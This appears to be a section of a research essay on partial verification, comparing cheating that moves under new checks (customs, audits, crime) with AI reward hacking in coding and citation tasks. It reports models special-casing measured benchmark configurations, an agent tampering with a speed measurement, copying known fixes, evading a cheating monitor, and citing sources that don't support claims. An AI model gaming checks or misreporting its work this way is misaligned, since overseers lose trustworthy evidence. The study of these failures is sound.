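An AI model has a similar target if approval depends on a pass mark. Suppose a rubric requires 70 points out of 100, and a model gets 20 of its points by bluffing on one criterion. If a new check removes those points, the model needs another 20 and may start bluffing on another criterion. A model that earns more reward for every extra point already had a reason to bluff there, and losing points on the first criterion doesn't strengthen that reason unless the two compete for the same budget. How much gaming a check moves elsewhere may therefore depend on whether the developer rewards the score itself or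 only a pass.

### Switching to another method

Yang studied importers in the Philippines who had more than one way to avoid duties (*Can Enforcement Backfire?*, 2008). Private inspectors verified the value and tariff category of shipments from nine Asian countries before they left for the Philippines. Shipments declared at less than $5,000 were exempt, so importers split up large shipments or understated their value. In 1990 the government lowered the limit to $2,500 and then to $500.

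Yang compared imports from the nine countries with imports from the rest of the world, which needed no inspection. Among imports from the nine countries, the share in shipments worth between $500 and $5,000 fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to the other imports, but the share going to export processing zones rose by 2.7 points. In these zones, licensed manufacturers can import materials without duty or inspection, and some importers reportedly diverted such goods into the domestic market. Yang could not rule out that total duty avoidance stayed the same.

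The shift to the zones was larger for goods with higher tariffs, which suggests that importers mainly wanted to avoid the duty. Some may have wanted to avoid the delay of an inspection instead. Some of the shift may also have been legal, since a manufacturer could move to a zone and qualify for the exemption.

Yang explains the pattern with a model of fixed and variable costs. An importer owes a total duty of D on its goods and smuggles a share s of them. This saves it Ds, but it pays a fixed cost F to set up the method and a variable cost vs², which rises steeply as it smuggles more. The importer gains most when it smuggles a share of D/2v, and its gain is then D²/4v − F.

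Suppose that splitting shipments has v = 80 and no fixed cost, while using a zone has v = 50 and a fixed cost of 20. An importer that owes 80 in duty gains 20 by splitting shipments and would gain only 12 in the zone, so it splits shipments and smuggles half its goods. The government then makes splitting harder, raising its v to 160. Splitting would now yield only 10, so the importer pays to set up in the zone, and the stricter enforcement has increased the share of goods it smuggles from half to 80 per cent.

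An importer that owes 40 would lose 12 by moving to the zone, so it keeps splitting shipments but smuggles an eighth of its goods instead of a quarter. The same check therefore reduces cheating by the small importer and increases it by the large one. Consistent with this, Yang found more switching among products with high tariffs and large import volumes.

AI training may have something like a fixed cost too, because a model has to find a new way of faking before training can reinforce it, but can then use it on thousands of tasks. This suggests that a check is more likely to move faking in a long training run on many similar tasks than in a short one, although Yang's data can't establish that.

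Yang estimates that the reform lost the Philippine government $36.8 million over fifteen months. Switching caused only part of this loss. The government lost $33.3 million in duties to the zones, but it also spent $28.0 million on the extra inspections, more than the $24.6 million that the reform brought in. It would therefore have lost money even without switching.

Yang (2008), in *Integrity for Hire*, found that revenue from import duties rose sharply after countries introduced import inspection programmes, while the growth of other tax revenue hardly changed. So the Philippine case does not show that inspecting imports is futile. The reform there closed one loophole in an existing programme while a more attractive one stayed open.

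### Partial relocation in Indonesia

Olken's experiment mainly tested audits by the central government. A village road project normally had about a 4 per cent chance of an audit. Officials in randomly selected villages learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come. The share of spending that went missing was about 28 per cent in the other villages and about eight percentage points lower in these.

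The auditors examined accounts and inspected roads, but did not check who had worked on them. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road than in other villages, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. These are large differences, since only about 30 per cent of households surveyed had someone working on the project. Olken suggests that officials who could no longer steal as much may have given jobs to their families instead.

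Officials expecting an audit might have hired relatives for an innocent reason, because they wanted workers they could trust. If so, we would expect them to also hire more people with many social ties in the village, but Olken found no clear sign of this. Relatives were also more likely to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Still, Olken calls the evidence for nepotism suggestive, not definitive.

Even on the less charitable reading, relocation did not cancel the benefit. The audited villages spent more of the money on their roads, and a relative who gets a job may still do the work. The experiment did not measure the cost of the extra nepotism, so the exact balance is unknown, but the jobs seem unlikely to have cost the villages as much as the audits saved.

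The existing pattern of theft also fits the idea that people cheat where it is easiest. Even without the new audits, villages reported almost exactly the prices they had paid, and nearly all the missing money came from overstating quantities. Anyone can ask the price of a cubic metre of gravel, but finding out how much lies under a road takes digging. Overstated quantities were therefore harder to detect, so officials preferred to cheat on them even without an extra check on prices.

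### Does crime usually move?

Criminologists have looked many times for crime that moves in response to a preventive measure, and their results are more encouraging than the Ecuadorian and Philippine cases, which might suggest that cheating nearly always moves. They call this effect displacement, which corresponds roughly to relocation. Sometimes crime also falls where the measure did not apply, and they call this opposite effect diffusion of benefits, which corresponds roughly to spillover.

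Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make crime harder or riskier in a particular setting. They concluded that displacement is the exception, and that when it happens, it is on average smaller than the reduction in crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives their results by type:

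| What might change | Times examined | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactic | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Overall, displacement and diffusion were about equally common, but only because evaluators so often looked at nearby places. In the 300 examinations that looked at something else, they found displacement in 28 per cent and diffusion in 17 per cent. A model that finds a new way to fake is more like a burglar who changes tactics than one who moves to the next street, so the record is less encouraging for the types of displacement most relevant to AI.

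One shouldn't read these percentages as probabilities. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* says that reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and that many of the evaluations had weak designs. Evaluators may also miss displacement if offenders switch to crimes that victims rarely report, such as shoplifting.

CREST's *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures*, a more recent review by a British security research centre, covers studies up to March 2021. Some displacement appeared in 38 of the 69 studies that tried to measure it, and diffusion appeared in 30 of the 33 that tried to measure that. These figures make diffusion look much more common, but researchers may have been more likely to measure it where they expected to find it. The counts also don't show how much crime moved. According to the review, researchers know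 far less about changes of tactic, target or offence than about changes of place.

Some of its examples resemble the problem of partial verification. After one scheme to mark household property, home burglaries fell but business burglaries rose. When the port of Rotterdam tightened security, traffickers began to use the people the checks depended on, port employees who could provide access cards or help them get past the checks.

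A meta-analysis, *Hot Spots Policing and Crime Reduction* (2019), found that concentrating police on small high-crime areas reduces crime there and seems to reduce it in the surrounding areas too. But in a large experiment in Bogotá, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) found that more policing and better city services had modest effects on the streets that received them, and that in most cases crime appeared to move to neighbouring streets. An earlier version of the paper estimated that total crime probably fell by no more than 2 to 3 per cent.

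In Bogotá, property crime seemed to move most easily, while violent crime may not have moved at all. Blattman and colleagues suggest that people who commit crimes for a lasting motive, such as money, look for another opportunity, while crimes of passion don't happen if the moment passes. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing similarly says that a casual shoplifter won't travel to a distant supermarket because the local one has installed better security, but a career criminal may learn a new method.

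Reinforcement learning resembles the career criminal because it keeps strengthening whatever earns reward for as long as training lasts, even after a check blocks one way of earning it. The general finding that crime rarely moves is therefore weak evidence that faking by AI models won't move. The tax and customs cases seem closer, because the people involved had a steady financial motive and an available alternative. But researchers chose to study these cases, so the cases can't show how often relocation happens.

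### Making work harder to assess

So far, the producer has looked for the easiest way to pass a fixed set of checks. Wang and Huang consider an AI that can also weaken the checks. It could do this without tampering with the verifier's code, by producing work so long or intricate that the verifier can no longer assess some of its qualities. They use "Goodhart regime" for gaming within a fixed evaluation and "Campbell regime" for gaming that reduces what the evaluation can cover.

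The effort budget B in their model also stands for the AI's capability. The AI can spend an amount m of it on making its work harder to assess, which leaves B − m for the work itself. This reduces the number of qualities the evaluation effectively covers from K₀ to K₀ − h(m), where h describes how well this effort works.

Their first conjecture is that there is a critical capability B*. Below it, the AI spends its whole budget on the work, because the first units of effort on each quality are so valuable. As the budget grows, extra work yields less and weakening the evaluation yields more, until above B* it becomes worthwhile to weaken the evaluation.

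The other conjecture is that the developer may then be worse off with a more capable AI, at least over some range above B*. Wang and Huang call this a capability trap. The developer gains from the AI's greater capability, but may lose more because the evaluation covers less and the AI diverts effort from the work. Only the relative returns change at B*, while the AI's aims stay the same.

Wang and Huang present both claims as conjectures. They have not shown in general that the net benefit of weakening the evaluation rises steadily with capability. If it doesn't, it could cross zero several times, and there would be no single threshold. The capability trap also requires the first conjecture to hold and the change at B* to be sharp enough. Wang and Huang expect that testing either conjecture will require sufficiently capable systems.

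A more basic gap is that, in the model Wang and Huang use for their proved results, an AI doesn't gain when the evaluation covers less. Each check adds to the reward the AI can earn, so losing a check lowers the best total it can reach. In the earlier example of a program with three qualities, the AI's own total is 4.95 when the developer checks correctness and readability, and 3.60 when the developer checks only correctness. An AI that spent resources to make readability impossible to assess would therefore reduce its own reward.

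The conjecture holds only if the AI gets credit for a quality that the verifier can't assess. This could easily happen when a tired reviewer approves a long proof after finding no mistakes, or when a model judge accepts an answer it can't fully check. Faking the quality then takes less effort if the work is obscure. But Wang and Huang do not specify such a payoff, and a verifier could remove it by rejecting whatever it couldn't follow, though it would also reject some good work.

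They also assume that an evaluation's effective coverage never increases as the AI becomes more capable, because more capable systems produce more complex work. This is plausible if the developer does nothing to offset the added complexity. But a more capable model can explain its work better, and developers can train for that, as Kim and Lee did with their separate translator model. Whether coverage shrinks therefore depends partly on what the developer rewards.

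A more capable AI can leave a developer worse off even if it never weakens the evaluation. In the maths example, the more capable model went back to faking even though the check had not changed.

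## What happens to code that only has to pass its tests?

In training, a model often gets the whole reward if its code passes the tests. A typical task comes from the history of an open-source project. The model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and a copy of the project from before programmers dealt with it. The verifier then runs new tests that the old code fails, plus older tests of the rest of the project, and approves the model's code if it passes them all.

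Tests check code only on the inputs that the test writers chose. They also don't check whether other programmers can read the code or whether it duplicates something the project already has. A machine-checked proof can cover every input, but it still leaves other qualities unchecked.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) gives an example from a C++ project. The task was to send every warning message through a new function, LOG_WARNING. For messages several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 kept sending only the first line through the function and printing the rest directly. Users get the same output either way, so testing the output can't reveal the difference. But if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its messages, only the first line of these warnings will go to the new place.

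### What maintainers reject

METR compared test results with maintainers' decisions, which gives an idea of how much such faults matter. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks like those above. Two of the four maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. They reviewed 296 patches (sets of changes) that five AI models wrote for 95 tasks, along with 47 human patches.

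To adjust for noise in the maintainers' judgement, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, the rate for the human patches. A model with an acceptance rate of 34 per cent would therefore score 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the models' average score was 24.2 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

METR also estimated the length of task each model could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant satisfying the maintainers. These estimates are rough because few tasks in the set are that long, but the difference between them is large.

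The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had poor code quality, such as wordy code or violations of the project's style rules. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or didn't fix the problem. Tests are supposed to catch the last two kinds of fault, so part of the gap is verifier error. Only the quality complaints concern something the tests never covered.

The models had only one attempt, so many of the rejected patches might have needed only another round of work. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems.

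The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments grew by an estimated 9.6 points a year, but with a standard error of 5.5 points, this is weak evidence that the problem is getting worse. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the gap seemed to shrink.

The unchecked qualities did not consistently get worse as new models passed more tests. They may have declined between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when many more patches passed the tests but maintainers also found more that passed without fixing the problem. With Claude Opus 4, many patches that would once have failed the tests had only quality faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, which the tests don't measure.

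That counts against simple relocation, but it doesn't show that testing improves code quality, since Anthropic may have trained its models for quality in other ways. GPT-5 wrote much weaker code than the Anthropic models of its time, though about as many of its patches passed the tests (61, against 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5). A developer's other choices can evidently affect qualities the tests don't check considerably.

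### Stricter checks on newer models

METR's study ends with models from 2025. For newer models, the best evidence comes from benchmarks that try to write down the maintainers' standards. One is FrontierCode, by Lu and colleagues at Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. Maintainers of well-known projects wrote its tasks and criteria. The verifier runs tests and checks whether a patch changes only what it needs to, and a model judge scores the patch's style. A patch that fails any of the criteria designated as "blockers" scores zero.

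Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks than the previous version and 43 per cent more blockers. Many of the new blockers cover things a careful programmer would do without being asked, such as fixing a second occurrence of the same bug.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
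| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between GPT-6 Astra and SWE-2 grew from about 3 points on the older version to 19 on the newer one, so models that look alike under one set of checks can differ a lot under a wider set. But the tasks also became harder, and a patch may score zero either because it was clumsy or because it didn't work, so the scores don't isolate code quality.

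On another benchmark of senior engineering work, Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding Leaderboards* give Claude Opus 5.5 a "tasteful solve rate" of 39.3 per cent, the highest of any model. Snorkel AI removed five tasks from the score because agents consistently cheated on them, for example by copying the fix from a newer release of the same software.

A maintainer's approval is also a partial check. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines patches that AI agents wrote to speed up programs and that maintainers accepted. Of 30 patches, 18 clearly improved performance on the main workload, while nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the patch also passed on the old, slow code.

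A test can pass on both the original and the faster program for a good reason, such as checking that they give the same answers. But such a test provides no evidence that the program got faster, and only one patch in nine included a test for speed. FrontierCode addresses this problem by running the model's own tests on the unfixed code and requiring them to fail.

### Code that an agent keeps extending

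An agent that works on a project for a long time builds on its own earlier code, so small faults may add up. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SlopCodeBench*, using 36 programming problems that grow in stages, 196 in all. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool for searching Python files and later has to add support for other languages and a way to search by the structure of the code. At each stage the agent gets a description of what the program should do and the code it has written so far, but not the tests.

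Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decay. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of the program's complexity that lies in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, they first give each function f a mass:

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

SLOC is the number of lines of code. CC, or cyclomatic complexity, is the number of independent paths through the function, so it rises with each "if" and loop. Erosion is the total mass of the functions with a CC above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function of 100 lines with a CC of 16, and four functions of 25 lines, each with a CC of 4. The big function has a mass of 160 and each small one has a mass of 20, so erosion is 160/240, or 0.67.

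That is close to the average of 0.68 for the agents' programs. Erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. The average program started with 3.6 highly complex functions and ended with 23.7. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the same main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240.

Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects written largely by people. The projects' average erosion was 0.34, half the agents' level, and their verbosity averaged 0.19, against 0.44 for the agents. The human code also got worse over time, but erosion rose in only 53 per cent of the projects. The agents' code got worse several times faster per stage than the human code did between sampled changes. This comparison of speeds is less reliable, because a stage adds a whole feature, while the interval between two sampled changes could contain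 a few edited lines or months of work.

The experiment shows what the models produce when the instructions mention only solving the problem. It involved no training, so it can't show that rewarding test results made them write this way. Orlanski and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid. It cut erosion by 34 to 58 per cent in three OpenAI models, but in two of them the code still got worse from stage to stage.

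Both models produced cleaner code, but GPT 5.5 also produced less code that passed every test. With GPT 5.3 Codex, erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42 and the share of stages that passed every test stayed at 11.2 per cent. With GPT 5.5, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages that passed every test fell from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent, or from 29 stages to 18. The ordinary results come from each model's best run, which may exaggerate the drop.

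Newer models don't always write cleaner code. Among OpenAI's models, erosion fell from 0.73 in GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 in GPT 5.5, while the share of fully correct stages rose from 9.7 to 14.8 per cent. But erosion rose from 0.70 in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 in Claude Opus 4.7.

The benchmark's leaderboard, published by Snorkel AI, has results for later models, though it may calculate the measures differently. GPT-6 Astra had an erosion of 0.70 at medium effort and 0.56 at very high effort, where it also solved slightly more stages. That fits the effort model, in which a larger budget improves unchecked qualities as well as checked ones. But this is only one pair of runs, and they used different versions of the agent software, so the evidence is weak.

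It is also unclear how much this kind of decay matters. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) reports that when an agent's code passed the earlier tests, later work on it was not detectably harder. None of the code properties the study examined predicted when the code would make the next task harder. Most of the later difficulty came from tests that an earlier change had broken and that agents almost never repaired.

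Rerunning all the old tests after each change may therefore be the most valuable extra check for keeping a program working. Human readers may still object to the long functions, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected patches for smaller problems.

### Programs that fit the measurement

The faults described so far are mostly neglect. Some programs go further and do well only where someone is measuring them.

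In an early experiment, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a small model on programming problems with a reward meant to reflect human approval. Human evaluators had a few minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Training did not make the model's programs more likely to be correct, but it raised the share of wrong programs that evaluators approved by about 18 percentage points. After training, the programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that people usually look for.

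Selection can have a similar effect without any training. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) found this with GPU kernels, the small programs that do heavy calculations on graphics chips. Gallego gave three leading models 22 tasks, each with a working kernel to start from. In each round, the model proposed a new version, and the system kept it if it gave correct results and ran faster in the measured configurations, such as certain grid sizes. After the last round, Gallego measured the winning kernel once in a configuration on which the model had received no feedback.

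In 53 runs, the final kernel was at least 5 per cent faster than the original in the measured configurations. In 16 of these (30 per cent), the gain did not carry over to the held-out configuration. In one task, the parameter d was 2 in every measured configuration. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a special fast route for d = 2, which made the kernel 8.14 times as fast as the original. In the held-out configuration, where d was 3, the kernel ran at 0.90 times the original speed. The instructions had asked for code that worked for any setting.

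Gallego attributes nine of the 16 failures to code that treated the measured configurations as special cases, and three to methods that suited only the measured kind of data. Two kernels gave wrong results in unmeasured cases. The other two failures were harmless, because the hardware was already running near its limit and no gain was possible. Excluding those two, 26 per cent of runs failed. In the 70 per cent of runs outside the 16 failures, the improvement extended beyond the measured cases.

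In three of the runs, which Gallego followed round by round, speed in the measured and held-out configurations rose together at first. Then a version that gave the measured configurations special treatment won a round. The measured score kept rising, but held-out performance dropped below that of the original kernel. The difficulty of the held-out configuration alone can't explain the drop, because earlier versions had done better on it.

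The descriptions of three tasks mistakenly revealed the held-out configuration, and some models wrote a special code path for it too. Their kernels then passed the final check without being any more general. Gallego reran these tasks with and without the revealing lines, and all four cases disappeared when the lines were removed. For one kernel, the held-out result fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times. A held-out measurement is therefore a good check on generality only while the producer can't predict it.

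*INFERENCEBENCH* (2026) reports a case of outright faking. Agents had two hours to make a language model answer requests as fast as possible on one chip. To stop them from gaining speed by ruining the model, the benchmark tested its accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions. The original model got 128 right, and the agent's version had to get at least 95 per cent of that, or 121.6.

One agent's server got 122 right, the lowest passing score. It also reported producing 118 million tokens (word fragments) per second, which is impossible on such hardware. The agent had interfered with how the benchmark measured speed. The accuracy check could not catch this because it tested only the server's answers.

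The agent probably did not aim to pass so narrowly. The final questions were different from those it could practise on, so it could not have predicted a score of exactly 122.

Such cases were a minority. A second check, in which a model judge inspected each run for forbidden methods, flagged 11 of 180 runs. A human audit of 50 runs found that the judge had missed one violation and flagged no runs wrongly. The judge's verdict affected only the final score, so the benchmark can't show what agents would do if they were trained against the judge.

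### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also fail correct code. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* described an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified with 731 public tasks. An automated process with some human review found 200 of the tasks broken, and experienced engineers put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken, and it withdrew its earlier advice to use the benchmark.

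Some of the broken tasks have tests that cover too little, so an incomplete fix passes. Others have tests that require details the task doesn't mention, such as a particular way of writing the solution, so they reject code that meets every stated requirement. The tests came from real projects, where programmers wrote them to confirm one particular change.

How often tests reject valid patches varies between benchmarks. METR had its maintainers review patches that failed the tests on 27 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for unfair tests. The tests had rejected a valid patch on only one of the 27 tasks.

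A test that is too strict can reject correct code, but it will always accept the project's original fix, because it was written around that fix. In training, a model that solves the problem in its own way may therefore fail, while a model that finds the original fix online and copies it will succeed. Faulty tests can make copying more rewarding than honest programming, just as a check that rejects sound derivations makes honest mathematics less rewarding.

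*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a report by the developers of the Qwen models, describes tasks with unclear instructions or mismatched tests, including tests that required a spelling mistake in the output. The team built an AI judge to find such tasks. Removing them from training improved results on two benchmarks and left a third about the same.

### What happened when a monitor was added

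The Qwen Team also trained a model with and without a check on how it reached its solutions. This is close to the cleanest design described earlier, in which two training runs differ only in the check.

The team had already removed some opportunities for cheating. It deleted later changes from the projects' histories, since these could contain the fix, and cut off internet access for tasks that didn't need it. After that, searching the history no longer seemed to help, as runs that did so passed the tests slightly less often than average. But in about 4 per cent of runs the model retrieved a finished solution from somewhere else, and 72 per cent of those passed, compared with 60 per cent overall. (These are only correlations, and a model may turn to shortcuts more often when a task is hard.)

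The new check was a monitor that examined everything the model did during a task, including its commands, the files it opened and the websites it visited. If this record matched a known pattern of cheating, such as opening the original fix on GitHub, the training algorithm reduced the reward. The averages over three versions of SWE-bench were:

| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
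|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no cheating flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests, cheating flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor had better test results, but over two-fifths of its successes involved a flagged shortcut. With the monitor, the overall success rate fell by about 8 points, while the share of clean solutions rose by 20 points. Penalising shortcuts seems to have led the model to solve more problems itself, as one would expect if doing so had become the easier way to earn the reward.

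The training curves support this. Without the monitor, clean solutions declined sharply late in training even as the model kept passing tests. So the reward for passing tests at first taught the model to program better and later to take shortcuts. This decline did not occur in the monitored run.

"Clean" means only that the monitor flagged nothing, which weakens this evidence. Solutions that used a trick the monitor didn't recognise would have counted as clean. The Qwen Team expected this, because a more capable model can find shortcuts that nobody saw in the first review. So at regular intervals during training, an AI reviewer examined a sample of runs, favouring those that had passed the tests or set off the monitor. The team added any new trick that kept recurring to the list of patterns, then continued training with the updated monitor.

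The table thus compares having no monitor with having one that the team kept improving. It doesn't show how long a fixed monitor would have kept working, or how many tricks the reviewer missed. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models become more capable. The experiment makes that plausible for shortcuts on coding tasks, but a claim about every possible reward needs more evidence.

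In another experiment, on web pages, the team changed what the judge looked at. When the judge read the code and looked at screenshots, the model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. When the judge assessed recordings of the page in use, with buttons clicked and forms filled in, code length stayed stable and the model did better on held-out tasks. A button that works in the browser usually requires working code behind it, which is harder to produce than extra lines.

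The coding monitor had the narrower purpose of checking where a solution came from. METR's maintainers could therefore still reject a solution for its style even if it was clean by the Qwen Team's definition.

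## What happens to citations when only the source's existence is checked?

The usual automatic check on a citation only confirms that the source exists, whereas a test suite at least runs the program. A citation can therefore pass even if neither the author nor the model has read the source.

### Five checks on one citation

Imagine an AI-written report on city transport. It states that a new bus lane cut journey times by 30 per cent, and it cites a page on the city council's website. A reader could check five things about this citation, listed here roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive:

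1. Whether the link opens. A script can find out in a second, and this link opens.
2. Whether the page is on the right topic. A glance is enough, and the page is about the bus lane.
3. Whether the page supports the claim. Someone has to read it. The council only expects journeys to get up to 10 per cent faster, so the citation fails.
4. Whether the source is fit for the purpose. Even if the page had reported a 30 per cent cut, it would be the council's account of its own project, and an independent traffic survey would be better evidence. Judging this takes some knowledge of the subject.
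5. Whether the model relied on the page. Nobody can tell from the report alone. A researcher has to experiment on the model, for example by changing the figure on the page to see if the answer changes too.

The order isn't strict, since noticing that a medical claim rests on a personal blog takes less time than reading the blog. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, argues that the citations AI products display often show only that a source exists, and sometimes don't show even that.

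The fifth check is for what Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) call faithfulness in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. A citation is correct if the source supports the statement, but faithful only if the source influenced the statement. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany. If the model answers "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then attaches a retrieved page that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. A citation can also be faithful but incorrect, for example if the model uses a page saying that Bonn is no longer the capital and cites it for the statement that Berlin is.

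Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57 per cent of citations in their experiments were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan found about one in seven for other models, which suggests that the rate varies a lot.

This hardly matters for Berlin, but it matters more on a disputed question, because a model that already has an answer can usually find a page that agrees with it. Every citation could then be correct even if the model ignored the opposing evidence.

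### Working links and unsupported claims

Onweller and colleagues applied the first three checks to 14 models. Each model searched the web and wrote reports on research questions, from a set of 130. A program then paired each cited sentence with its source and fetched the page, and a model judge decided whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence. These are some of the results:

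| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave working links at least 94 per cent of the time, but the share of claims their sources supported ranged from 39 to 77 per cent. GPT-5.4 had one broken link in 2,159, yet its sources supported fewer than half of its claims.

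Support also fell as the models searched more. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150. For GPT-5.4, support fell from 79 to 17 per cent, and more than half of that drop came between 2 and 10 calls. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80 to 58 per cent. The scores for working links and relevant pages stayed above 92 per cent throughout, so someone who checked only those would have missed the drop in support.

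Onweller and colleagues think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources. That is plausible, but parts of the method may exaggerate both the decline and the overall gap.

When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. If a model writes four sentences and only the last is based on the cited source, the source still has to support all four. A model that cites less often within a passage would therefore score worse, even if it was just as accurate.

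The result may also depend on how much of each page the judge read. To decide whether a page was on topic, it was given only the first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't state a limit for judging whether a page supported a claim. If the same limit applied, the judge would have marked a claim from page 30 of a long document as unsupported, and deeper searches may well turn up more long documents.

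The results at low search depths may also rest on few citations. The tables give no counts, but GPT-5.4's 78.6 per cent would fit 11 citations out of 14, and Claude Opus 4.6's scores at 10 calls (92.3 and 74.4 per cent) would fit 36 and 29 out of 39. Larger samples could give the same percentages. People reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts to calibrate it, but the paper gives no rate of agreement.

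The gap is probably real, because audits using other methods have also found one. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study in *Nature Communications*, compared the statements in models' medical answers with the sources the models gave. Depending on the model, 50 to 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported. In an earlier version of the study, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the model used to judge support agreed with a panel of doctors 88 per cent of the time.

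These figures look worse than Onweller and colleagues' partly because they count whole answers. If an answer makes ten statements and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being supported, about 35 per cent of answers will be fully supported.

### Choosing a good source and using it faithfully

A model can also accurately report a poor source. In the largest study of this, *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with web search 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Their dataset, CITETRACE, contains 761,495 citations that they could compare with the cited page.

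A model judge found that 30.6 per cent of the citations distorted their source. Another 27.1 per cent (the two groups overlap) came from a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog on a medical question. The results differed by provider:

| Provider | Distorts its source | Unsuitable source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12.9% | 31.3% |
| Perplexity | 28.2% | 30.5% |
| Google | 31.9% | 31.4% |
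| xAI | 41.6% | 24.7% |
| OpenAI | 43.8% | 11.7% |

OpenAI's models cited the best sources but had the most distortion. Anthropic's had the least distortion, but they cited far more blogs. A buyer who selects for only one of these qualities can therefore do worse on the other, even if no developer has trained a model on either.

The size of the trade-off is uncertain, because Seo and colleagues measured distortion differently for different providers. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, they scored the last two sentences before the citation mark, which may include a sentence the citation was not meant to cover. For Anthropic, they scored a passage that its interface returns with each citation, which appears to be text from the source itself. In one of their examples, about exercise after giving blood, the scored sentence matches the cited page almost word for word. Text copied from a source will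 nearly always be scored as faithful to it, so Anthropic's distortion figure of 12.9 per cent may be much too low.

One of Seo and colleagues' examples of fabrication also looks wrong. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4 per cent of people infected with Covid did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The researchers count this as fabricated because the model calculated the figure itself. But the page gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, so a reader could confirm the figure in a minute.

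The definition of distortion is too narrow. It covers claims that are absent from the source or that the model took out of context. It leaves out exaggerated claims, and also claims that the source contradicts, which score one level higher. Only 61.2 per cent of citations were fully supported.

Seo and colleagues couldn't fetch the pages for 37 per cent of citations, which adds to the uncertainty. They describe their failure rates as lower bounds because many of the missing pages were forums. But many others were PDFs, often official reports or research papers, and including these would have lowered the share of unsuitable sources.

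Among the eight models not from Anthropic, those that distorted less still tended to choose worse sources. But these eight come from only four providers, and models from the same provider share a search engine, so this is closer to four observations than eight.

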